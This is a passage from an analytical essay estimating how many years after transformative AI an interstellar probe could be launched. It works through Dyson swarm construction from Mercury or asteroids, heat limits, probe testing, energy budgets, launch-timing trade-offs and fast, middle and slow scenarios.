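| Hovering mirror | 0.78 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 4 years |

The film also needs struts, however, and because a mirror only redirects light, the swarm needs generators and radiators to produce power. Bradbury found that radiators, which get heavier the cooler they run, were the heaviest part of the solar-powered computers he proposed. If these extra parts weighed ten times as much as the iron film, lifting the swarm at 1,000 K would take about 500 years instead of 45. Thinner collectors are still the best answer to the heat objection, because they eliminate most of the work that would produce the heat.

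They speed up growth much less. Using 500 times less material per collector makes g 500 times larger, but with a five-year lag the doubling time falls only from eight and a half months to four.

### Mining asteroids

Builders could mine the asteroid belt instead of Mercury. The belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, enough for seven swarms of the thin iron film if all of it were usable. Heat is much less of a problem there because the mass is spread over many small bodies, which have far more surface area per kilogram and very little gravity to overcome.

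This works only if the collectors are thin. According to a calculation in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), the asteroid belt has enough material for a shell one millimetre thick only within 9% of Earth's distance from the Sun, where the shell would reach about 1,000 K.

Asteroids have other drawbacks. Sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, although a film 500 times thinner more than makes up for this. Moving finished collectors from Ceres to Mercury's orbit takes about a year by the fuel-saving route, which adds to the construction lag. The collectors could stay in the belt, but then the swarm would need 50 times as much area to catch the same light.

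*3 stages of competition for the long term future* favours building the swarm from asteroids and estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. Asked about the range, the author described an unpublished model and said to treat the figures as a subjective opinion. The author also thought that turning asteroid material into collectors might take only days or weeks, which would suggest a much shorter total unless something else, such as a shortage of a rare material, slowed construction. The range is therefore weak evidence, especially for the 20-year minimum.

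### Keeping the heat off the surface

Other replies keep the plan to use all of Mercury and propose ways to move the heat. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) answered Leitl by suggesting that the heat go first into the planet, then into the departing cargo and finally into radiators.

Mercury itself would be a poor heat sink. Heat spreads through rock so slowly that it would penetrate only about 25 metres in ten years. Even if machines could spread the Sun's full output evenly through the planet, its temperature would rise by more than two degrees a second.

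Sending waste heat away in the cargo is more promising. Rock that leaves 2,000 degrees hotter than it started carries away about one megajoule per kilogram. A 90% efficient launcher that used nine megajoules to lift each kilogram would waste about the same amount, so the surface would not have to radiate any of the launcher's heat. But the power receivers would also produce waste heat. Bradbury guessed that they could convert 70% to 90% of a laser beam tuned to suit them. At 90%, the total waste would be about twice what the cargo could carry, and at 70% about five times.

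Radiators on tall towers could in principle handle the rest of the heat, but they would have to be on the scale of a small swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, about 99% of the mass leaves in the last four years. If half the power used to remove it became waste heat, cooling the planet would take radiators at 1,000 K with about 3,400 times the area of Mercury's surface.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* proposes a launcher that throws rock a few hundred metres above the surface, where a large metal scoop on a passing orbit closes around it. The scoop supplies most of the energy and retains the heat of the collision, which it can radiate far from the planet. The essay leaves open how large a scoop must be to survive and how soon it could return. Survival looks difficult because the rock hits at more than four kilometres a second and releases about nine megajoules per kilogram,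 roughly enough to boil the same mass of iron. Each scoop would have to be many times heavier than its catch and would need its speed restored after every pass.

Bradbury's last resort was to vaporise Mercury and let it condense on cool surfaces further out. This would remove the need for machines on the ground, but supplying the power would take a large part of a finished swarm, so the method can't help build the first part. Mirrors alone wouldn't be enough, because they can't heat anything beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. The collectors would have to turn sunlight into electricity and send the power to Mercury as laser light or microwaves.

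### Which launches need a swarm

Most interstellar launches need so little of a swarm that the heat limit never applies. The table gives the collectors each target requires at Mercury's distance, again assuming that a launch may use 1% of a year's energy:

| Target | Share of a full swarm | Collector area (km²) | Doublings from 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-tonne probe | 2 × 10^−11 | 1 million | 20 |
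| 500-tonne replicator, fission brake, 20% of light speed | 8 × 10^−9 | 330 million | 28 |
| 500-tonne replicator, fusion brake, 50% | 2 × 10^−7 | 10 billion | 33 |
| 500-tonne replicator, fission brake, 50% | 0.04% | 1.7 × 10^13 | 44 |
| 30-gram replicators to every reachable galaxy | 0.6% to 7% | 2.4 × 10^14 to 2.8 × 10^15 | 48 to 51 |
| Full swarm | 100% | 4.2 × 10^16 | 55 |

If all the collectors' power went to the launch for a year, every target except the one in the last row would need between six and seven fewer doublings.

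The first three launches stay within the 34 doublings that a surface at 1,000 K allows, even with half-millimetre iron. The heavy replicator with a fission brake at half the speed of light needs more than 34. At the steady rate after those doublings, lifting enough thick collectors for it would take about nine years. Lifting enough thin film would take about a week, so in practice the time would depend on the factories and mass drivers.

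The first probe therefore would not have to wait the full 31 or 36 years. With eight-and-a-half-month doublings, the collectors for the 35-tonne probe would be ready after about 14 years, and those for the heavy replicator at 20% of light speed after about 20. With three-month doublings, these times fall to five and seven years. All these times are counted from when the first square kilometre is working on Mercury, and the 35-tonne probe could probably get its power sooner from Earth.

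Only the plan to send 500-tonne replicators to every reachable galaxy would occupy a complete swarm for long. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there might cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would shorten the time with fission rockets from 938 years to between one and nine.

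## From industrial capacity to an actual launch

Besides enough energy, a launch requires a working probe and launcher. Somebody must also give up part of industry's output for it and prefer launching now to launching a faster probe later.

### Designing and testing the probe

In an essay, Epoch AI asks how much sooner a technology would arrive if AIs worked a hundred times faster than people. For a probe, the answer depends on how much of the work is testing. Suppose people would need 40 years to design a self-replicating probe and eight years to test it. The AIs would finish the design in about five months, but the tests would still take eight years. The total would fall from 48 years to 8.4, a factor of less than six.

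Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who suggested the million-tonne colony on Mercury, expects something similar for nanotechnology. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as kokotajlod, that a million superintelligent AIs would easily find brilliant ideas. He was unsure whether experimental data or computing power would limit them more.

Engineers can speed up some tests. When a probe travels at half the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars hits it like a proton beam. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the gas's density at about 600,000 protons per cubic metre. An accelerator with a beam a hundred times as intense could give a sample the whole trip's dose in a month. Engineers can also test many copies at once. A thousand replicators running for a month provide 83 years of operation between them, although they wouldn't reveal a seal that fails only in its third year.

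Other tests take as long as the process they check:

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| Three generations of replicators, if each takes a year | 3 years |
| The same trial on Ceres, including the flight there | 4.3 years |
| Braking from half light speed at a tenth of Earth's gravity | 5.3 years |
| Cruise to the nearest star at 50% of light speed | 8.5 years |
| Cruise to the nearest star at 20% | 21 years |

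The braking burn needs nearly six megawatts of exhaust power per kilogram of rocket, over a hundred times the heat a commercial reactor produces per kilogram of fuel. Braking harder would shorten the burn but require even more power. Engineers could test the braking rocket before the launcher exists by firing it from rest. A complete test would accelerate the 30-gram payload to half the speed of light, so the test would itself be an interstellar launch.

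Dust is harder to prepare for, because nobody knows how many large grains there are. Sandberg mentions evidence that they may be more common than expected. A grain a tenth of a millimetre across, weighing 2.5 micrograms, would hit a craft travelling at half the speed of light with 35 megajoules, the energy of about eight kilograms of TNT. Small flyby craft could count such grains, but at 20% of light speed they would need five years to sample the first light year.

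The builders could skip some tests and send more probes instead. If each untested probe had a one in ten chance of arriving, and failures were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten arrived. Sending ten would take ten times the energy of sending one, so industry would have to double about 3.3 more times. That would take 3.3 years with yearly doublings, longer than a two-year test programme, but only 3.3 months with monthly doublings. The failures might not be independent, though, because a shared design fault could destroy all ten probes.

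Much of the development can take place while industry grows. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests that people may develop self-replication before interstellar flight. Industry in space would need self-replication anyway, so replicators could go through several generations on the Moon during the start-up period and the first doublings. Shrinking them to 30 grams would still be a separate project.

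The builders can't finish testing the launcher so early, because the last tests need almost full power. If the launcher pushes the probe for a year, its beam has to stay on the probe until it is a quarter of a light year away. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, lists aiming accuracy and stability during acceleration among the challenges of such speeds. A full-power trial would use as much energy as a launch, so the builders might as well use it to launch a real probe.

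If industry doubles every year or two, it seems reasonable to allow one to three years of further work for the 35-tonne probe after the power supply is ready. If industry doubles every month, the power could be ready years before the probe, and development would account for most of the delay, as it would for a small flyby.

### The share of output

Most of the doubling counts so far assume that a launch may use 1% of a year's energy. With a smaller share, industry has to grow further first:

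**extra doublings = log2 (old share ÷ new share)**

Cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% adds log2(100), or 6.6 doublings. That is 6.6 years if industry doubles every year and 13 if it doubles every two. For the 35-tonne probe, the counts are:

| Share of a year's energy | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Energy supply needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 31 terawatts |
| 10% | 3.9 | 310 terawatts |
| 1% | 7.3 | 3,100 terawatts |
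| 0.1% | 10.6 | 31 petawatts |
| 0.01% | 13.9 | 310 petawatts |
| 0.00013% | 20.2 | 24,000 petawatts |

At 0.01%, the necessary supply exceeds all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the launch would have to wait for industry in space. If supply doubles every year, saving energy for several years would bring the launch forward by at most a year, because all the earlier years together provide only as much energy as the latest one.

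The smallest share in the table comes from *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011). Millis found that the propulsive energy of Space Shuttle launches, as a share of total US energy use, peaked at 1.3 millionths in 1985. He assumed that the world would devote the same share to a ten-tonne probe that stops at Alpha Centauri. If the energy supply grows at 1.9% a year, an advanced rocket could then launch the probe around 2566. The supply would have to grow 35,000-fold, or 15 doublings, which would take 15 years if it doubled annually. At a 1% share, the same probe would need about two doublings.

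The energy used for propulsion is a poor guide to how much a society will spend on a launch, because most of the Shuttle's cost was in people and hardware. NASA's budget was roughly 0.7% of US GDP at the height of the Apollo programme, so a 1% share is ambitious but not absurd, especially for a single year.

### Who would pay early

Kokotajlo argues that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that everyone with the technology would race to expand their economy because a one-year lead would be decisive. On this view, few would spend much on a probe that returns nothing for decades.

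He was replying to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whose author disagreed. A country far behind on Earth could turn to solar collectors in space and overtake the leader there. It might manage this if it already had mines and factories in space, or if its rivals were too busy competing to spare anything. It might also succeed by investing an extreme share of its output or by building up slowly in secret. Another commenter doubted that the country could keep this secret, since it would need a programme larger than Apollo.

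The leading country may also have a reason to go to space. In his Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson argues that a country with a temporary economic lead could make it permanent by taking a matching share of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take more than that.

In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. This concentration weakens the case that an underdog would launch first, unless the underdog owns the rockets.

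The dispute is mainly about industry in space, which can replace the resources invested in it by producing more industry. An interstellar launch can't, but it would slow a fast-growing economy very little. Suppose industry doubles every year and reinvests everything. Giving up 1% of one year's output leaves it half a percent smaller, a delay of less than three days. A government could accept that delay even in a close race, so the share of output spent on a launch depends more on whether anybody wants to send a probe.

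### When a later ship arrives first

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap" in which travellers may keep postponing departure because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. But each improvement in speed saves less time than the last, so there is a best date to leave.

Suppose a craft of fixed mass receives a fixed share of an energy supply that grows at a rate λ. Well below the speed of light, its speed is proportional to the square root of its energy, so the achievable speed grows at λ/2. If a trip starting today would take T₀ years, the total time to arrival after a wait of t years is

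**t + T₀ × e^(−λt/2)**

The second term is the travel time on the day of departure, T. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to t is zero:

**1 − (λ ÷ 2) × T = 0, so T = 2 ÷ λ**

If the trip would take longer than 2/λ, another year of growth shortens it by more than a year, so travellers who leave a year later arrive sooner. At 3% growth, the travellers should leave once the trip time has fallen to about 67 years. Reaching the nearest star in that time requires about 6% of the speed of light. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's example of a six-light-year trip with growth of 1.4% a year. The best departure was about 635 years away and the trip would take 145 years, close to the 144 that the formula gives.

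Heller found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1. If that continued, waiting for a faster craft would never bring an earlier arrival once the trip took less than about 22 years. He also corrected the calculation for relativity, since extra energy adds less and less speed as a craft approaches the speed of light. For Alpha Centauri, the best launch speed was 19.6% of light speed, almost exactly Starshot's target. Heller warned that such growth rates are hard to predict.

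With yearly doublings, 2/λ is only 2.9 years, less than light takes to reach the nearest star. By the simple rule, travellers should therefore keep waiting until they can approach light speed. The relativistic correction ends the wait somewhat earlier:

| Energy doubles every | 2 ÷ λ | Best speed (share of light speed) | Trip to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 67 years | 6% | 67 years |
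| 2 years | 5.8 years | 56% | 7.6 years |
| 1 year | 2.9 years | 76% | 5.6 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 98% | 4.3 years |

These speeds apply to a craft whose mass stays the same, such as a flyby. A probe that brakes with a rocket gains much less from waiting, because its launch mass rises steeply with speed. With yearly doublings and Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, the best speed is only 29% of light speed. For the 500-tonne replicator on the 1% budget, the times compare as follows:

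| Speed | Years of growth | Years of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of light speed | 15.6 | 21.2 | 37 |
| 29% | 20.2 | 14.6 | 35 |
| 50% | 31.3 | 8.5 | 40 |

There is no reason to delay launching the 30-gram replicator until more energy is available. If the hardware existed, today's energy supply could send it at about 37% of light speed, and it would arrive in under 12 years. The 35-tonne version would need seven years of growth before its eight-and-a-half-year trip, so it would arrive about four years later.

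Kennedy assumed steady growth. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, he advised against delaying a launch in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery in one sector is unlikely to change the overall growth rate much. Transformative AI, however, could speed up many sectors at once. A probe that left on a 67-year trip just before that happened could arrive after one that left 20 years later and traveled at a tenth of light speed. Once growth slows, for instance because Earth has little room left for solar panels, waiting becomes less worthwhile again.

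### Races and cheap early probes

Competition can make an early launch more attractive. Kennedy (2013) expects the wait calculation to encourage rival groups, because only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment. Sandberg gives the longest delay that a faster ship can make up:

**acceptable delay = distance × (1 ÷ slower speed − 1 ÷ faster speed)**

A probe travelling to the nearest star at 50% of light speed can launch nearly 13 years after one travelling at 20% and arrive at the same time. If two rivals can see each other's plans, the richer one can wait and still win by sending faster probes to the same places. The poorer one may do better to launch early and in secret, or to gamble on fast probes that will probably fail. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a place that somebody else has claimed. If latecomers could take it by force, arriving first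 would be worth less.

A poorer group can also reach a distant destination before a richer one. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies directly to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *To reduce astronomical waste* that even a small gain in speed justifies a long wait before launch, because the expansion of the universe carries only about one galaxy a year out of reach and billions remain. Commenters replied that this suits a unified civilisation, but that competing groups would launch with whatever they had. One added that sending slow ships now doesn't prevent anyone from sending faster ones later.

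That is especially true of probes that need little energy to launch. Launching the 30-gram replicator at 20% of light speed would take about as much energy as the world now supplies in 15 minutes, so it would barely delay a faster one. Millis adds that launching soon and often makes sense if the aim is to stimulate new technology. The first launch could therefore be a small craft that its builders expect a later one to overtake. They would have more reason to wait for the best date to launch a 500-tonne replicator, because it would need far more energy.

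## Putting the steps together: fast, middle and slow estimates

The crudest estimate multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time. Starting from today's world energy supply, the 35-tonne probe needs about seven doublings, the 500-tonne replicator at half the speed of light about 31, and a full Dyson swarm about 42. At a constant pace, that growth takes this many years:

| Doublings | 1 month each | 4 months each | 1 year each | 2 years each |
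|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7 | 14 |
| 31 | 2.6 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| 42 | 3.5 | 14 | 42 | 84 |

The estimates in the grid range from seven months to 84 years. The doubling time accounts for more of that range than the target does, because the estimates increase 24-fold from the first column to the last but only sixfold from the top row to the bottom.

Seven months isn't a believable delay, because it leaves out the start-up period. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder found that energy production couldn't double even once in the first two years after full automation, however much of its output the economy reinvested. The lower rows require more doublings than the eight or so that Earth has room for. The rest would have to happen in space, where industry starts from whatever rockets can carry, so the heavy replicator could take longer than its row shows.

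### Three scenarios

The scenarios below add these missing pieces. In them, k is the number of doublings it takes for the doubling time to halve, and the floor is the shortest doubling time industry can reach.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, launched at half light speed | 30 grams | 30 grams | 500 tonnes |
| Share of a year's energy | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Energy supply needed | 310 terawatts | 1,030 terawatts | 5 × 10^10 terawatts |
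| Where industry grows | Earth | Earth | Space, from a 100,000-tonne seed |
| Doublings after the start-up period | 5.5 | 7.3 | 38.9 |
| First of these doublings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| k | 3 | 5 | no learning |
| Floor | 1 month | 3 months | never reached |
| **Start-up period (years)** | 3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| **Growth (years)** | 2.1 | 6.2 | 78 |
| **Extra time for a slow second doubling (years)** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
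| **Work after the power is ready (years)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total (years)** | 6.6 | 14.7 | 91 |

The doublings on Earth start from today's electricity use of 3.3 terawatts, because a launcher runs on electricity. The first doubling happens during the start-up period, so the growth line excludes it. The second has its own line because the economy still won't have quite the right mix of industries. In Binder's model, with half of output invested and a half-year construction lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years. In the fast and middle scenarios, it takes twice as long as the third.

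### The fast estimate

The launcher for the 35-tonne probe draws 31 terawatts for a year. If society gives it a tenth of its energy, total supply has to reach 310 terawatts:

**log2(310 ÷ 3.3) = 6.5 doublings**

One of these belongs to the start-up period, which leaves 5.5. The first three take six months each and the remaining two and a half take three months each:

**3 × 6 + 2.5 × 3 = 25.5 months, or 2.1 years**

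**3 + 2.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.6 years**

No industry in space has to grow first, provided that lasers on the ground can push the probe.

A doubling time of six months is the middle of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* for an industry that has already rebuilt itself around robots. Doubling that fast also requires a power system like Binder's one-year plastic film, since today's solar plants would limit industry to doubling every 17 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. Their supply chains are longer, and it is harder to work out from basic physics how fast they could multiply.

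The schedule leaves little time for testing. Braking from half light speed at a tenth of Earth's gravity takes 5.3 years, so the builders would have to begin a full-length test of the rocket within 16 months of the arrival of transformative AI or launch without one. Even this scenario takes several times longer than the "year or two" that Cotra forecast, as quoted by Epoch AI, although she may have meant only the design.

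### The middle estimate

Here the launch gets 3% of a year's energy, so total supply has to reach 31 ÷ 0.03 = 1,030 terawatts. That is 8.3 doublings of electricity, or 7.3 after the start-up period. (It is a coincidence that the 1% budget also gave 7.3 when the count started from total energy supply.) The first five take a year each and the others six months:

**5 × 1 + 2.3 × 0.5 = 6.2 years**

**5.5 + 6.2 + 1 + 2 = 14.7 years**

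Solar panels for 1,030 terawatts would cover about as much land as people might plausibly give up. With a 1% share, the panels would need three times as much land, and the launch would come about nine months later.

Again, industry in space doesn't have to grow first. If the launcher had to be in orbit and half the power was lost on the way up, the power supply would have to double once more, which by then would take six months. Rockets could carry up the receivers while the power supply was still growing.

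The one-year doubling time is somewhat optimistic, because Binder's similar figure leaves out consumption. With a first doubling of 17 months, the total rises to 17.6 years. Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* implies a similar wait of 13 to 18 years from transformative AI to an industry a thousand times larger, but it also assumes yearly doublings, so it adds little independent support.

### The slow estimate

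On the 1% budget, launching the 500-tonne replicator with a fission brake takes an energy supply of 5 × 10^22 watts, far more than Earth could produce. Suppose that by the end of the start-up period rockets have landed 100,000 tonnes of machinery on the Moon, which takes about 4,000 Starship flights. At one kilogram per kilowatt, this seed supplies 10^11 watts:

**log2(5 × 10^22 ÷ 10^11) = 38.9 doublings**

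**38.9 × 2 = 78 years**

**10 + 78 + 3 = 91 years**

Industry on Earth would meanwhile double eight times in 16 years. Those years overlap with the first 16 in space, so adding them would count the same time twice. The 62 years in the grid are too short because they are calculated as if all of today's industry were already in space.

Earth could send more mass later. After 16 years, the seed would have grown to about 26 million tonnes of industry. Landing another 100 million tonnes at that point would save 4.6 years but take four million flights.

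People consume half of output in this scenario. The two-year doubling time already accounts for that, so lengthening it to four years would count consumption twice and raise the total to 169 years.

The weakest part of the scenario is that nothing improves for 78 years, even though AI could work on every machine in the economy. With a k of 10, the slowest learning that seems likely, and a three-month floor, growth takes

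**10 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 8.9 × 0.25 = 37 years**

and the total falls to 50. That saves about as much time as cutting the doubling time to one year without any learning.

The fission rocket is also a strange choice for such a large probe, because the builders would have to process about a fortieth of Mercury to get enough uranium, which is more than 150 times the mass of the solar collectors. A fusion brake needs no uranium and only 28 doublings in space, which cuts the total to 69 years. If the builders in the slow scenario launched the 35-tonne probe instead, Earth could supply the power and the wait would be about 33 years. The 91-year estimate therefore depends on combining several pessimistic choices.

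### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the middle scenario at a time and keeps the rest:

| Input | Low and high values | Total (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch target | 30 grams at 20% of light speed; 500 tonnes at 50% | 7.5 to 21.8 | 14.3 |
| First doubling | 4 months; 2 years | 10.1 to 21.8 | 11.7 |
| Start-up period | 3 years; 10 years | 12.2 to 19.2 | 7.0 |
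| Share of a year's energy | 10%; 0.1% | 13.8 to 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Fission rocket's efficiency | 90%; 50% | 14.7 to 17.5 | 2.8 |
| Learning | k of 3; none | 13.3 to 15.8 | 2.5 |
| Work after the power is ready | 1 year; 3 years | 13.7 to 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Floor on doubling time | 1 month; 3 months | 14.7 | 0 |

The heavy replicator, the 0.1% share and the less efficient rocket all need more power than Earth's land can supply. The totals for these cases combine the slow scenario's 100,000-tonne seed with the middle scenario's doubling times.

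The launch target comes first because its range is so wide. A 30-gram replicator at 20% of light speed needs no growth in energy supply, so only the start-up period and the final work remain. Even the start-up period might be unnecessary if today's factories could build the launcher. The heavy replicator adds only seven years, because most of its extra doublings happen after learning has shortened the doubling time to three months.

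Learning and the floor rank low only because the 35-tonne probe needs few doublings. For the heavy replicator, removing learning would raise the middle total from 22 years to 45, and lowering the floor from three months to one would cut it by three and a half years.

During the start-up period, construction lags matter more than savings rates. In Binder's model, a one-year lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling of electricity, while capping investment at 30% of output adds 1.4 years. Without lags, the first doubling would take less than six years even if people consumed 80% of output. Finding out how quickly robot crews could open power stations would therefore improve the estimate for the light probe more than refining the savings rate would.

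These ranges aren't equally likely, and several inputs are probably correlated. AI that designs better factories would probably shorten the start-up period, the first doubling and the final tests, while a war or a strict treaty could lengthen all of them. The fast and slow totals are therefore more likely than they would be if the inputs were independent.

### Forecasts that assumed ordinary growth

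In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin about 200 years later. His ship would be propelled by exploding 300,000 hydrogen bombs, reach about 3% of the speed of light and carry 10,000 tons. It would cost $100 billion, a sixth of the gross national product (GNP) he used. Once GNP had grown a thousandfold, the ship would be as affordable as a $100 million Saturn V Moon rocket was in 1968.

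Dyson assumed 4% growth a year, which gives

**ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.04) = 176 years**

so "about 200" is a little generous. Centauri Dreams' *An Interstellar Provocation* (2012) called 4% a "sizzling" rate by the standards of its day. At 3%, the wait is 234 years.

The forecast also depends on how much people are willing to spend. If the economy were a thousand times larger, the ship would cost less than 0.02% of yearly output. If people were willing to spend 1%, the economy would have to grow only 17-fold, which takes 72 years at 4% annual growth.

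Dyson counted money because the ship's energy comes from its own fuel. The bombs would release about 1.3 × 10^21 joules, two years of today's world energy supply, but almost none of that need come from power stations. For any ship that carries nuclear fuel for its departure, counting doublings of energy supply can greatly overstate the wait, and the cost of fuel and hardware is a better measure.

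Millis based the estimates on energy instead, and considered a ship for 500 colonists as well as the ten-tonne probe. The colony ship has no particular destination and only has to escape the Sun's gravity, which takes a speed of 42 kilometres per second. At that speed, the nearest star is about 30,000 years away. Millis expected the launch to be possible around 2196 if all the launch energy went into the ship's motion, or in 2482 with an advanced rocket.

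The dates follow correctly from the assumptions. The table compares them with the same growth at one doubling a year, before any start-up period or fixed delays:

| Launch | Growth needed | Doublings | Years at the assumed growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's ship | 1,000-fold, GNP | 10 | 176 at 4% | 10 |
| Millis's colony ship, no rocket losses | 34-fold, energy | 5 | 189 at 1.9% | 5 |
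| Millis's ten-tonne probe, with a rocket | 35,000-fold, energy | 15 | 559 at 1.9% | 15 |
| 35-tonne probe on the 1% budget | 154-fold, energy | 7.3 | 171 at 3% | 7.3 |

Millis found it striking that three studies using different methods all put the first launch about two centuries away. The third, by Brice Cassenti in 1982, extrapolated vehicle speeds. But all three assumed that past trends would continue, so their agreement is little evidence about a world in which machines build machines.

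Millis's estimate for the ten-tonne probe depends heavily on how fast energy production grows. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Raising the rate by one standard deviation moves the estimate from 2566 to 2301, while lowering it by the same amount moves it to 8551.

At 3% growth, one doubling takes 23.4 years and seven take 164 years, so shortening the start-up period from ten years to three would hardly matter. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. That is slightly too strong, since people could automate everything and then choose to consume the output or forbid new factories. But Dyson's and Millis's forecasts do describe a world without an industrial explosion, and they still look reasonable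 for that world.

### Common mistakes

Some estimates wrongly apply the doubling time of one industry to another. For example, multiplying 7.3 doublings of energy supply by the six-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière found for humanoid robots gives a launch in under four years. But the launcher would need power stations, and the doubling time for robots doesn't measure how fast those can be built.

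Published papers contain slips of this kind too. To calculate the total power of sunlight reaching Earth, Millis multiplied 164 watts per square metre, an average that includes the night side, by the area of a flat disc facing the Sun. The result is about an eighth of the true figure, a gap of three doublings, which would take over a century at Millis's growth rate. The launch dates don't depend on this number.

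Millis also warned that the "quadrillion" used in American energy statistics meant something else in Britain, where in older usage it was 10^24 instead of 10^15 (Millis printed 10^25). Confusing the two would put an estimate off by 30 doublings. The mistake would be easy to spot, because people would already seem to use about 90,000 times as much energy as the Sun delivers to Earth.

Others mistake a construction lag for a doubling time, as readers of the 31-year Mercury timetable often do. One can check for this mistake by dividing the total time by the supposed doubling time, raising 2 to the resulting power, and comparing the answer with the planned growth.

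Growth curves can also run past physical limits. In Millis's table, which assumes growth of 1.89% a year, humanity uses as much power as the whole galaxy by the year 5007. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so even light couldn't reach most of it in 3,000 years. Growth on Earth can be checked in a similar way, by converting the final energy supply into the area of land the panels would cover and the degrees of warming it would cause.

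An estimate that ignores the start-up period has energy supply doubling within months of the AI's arrival, before anyone could have built the power stations. The opposite error is to count some growth twice, such as the first doubling of electricity. Writing down the date and the power supply at the end of each stage helps. If a stage begins with less power than the previous one ended with, the estimate has probably counted some growth twice, unless industry is starting again from a small seed in space.
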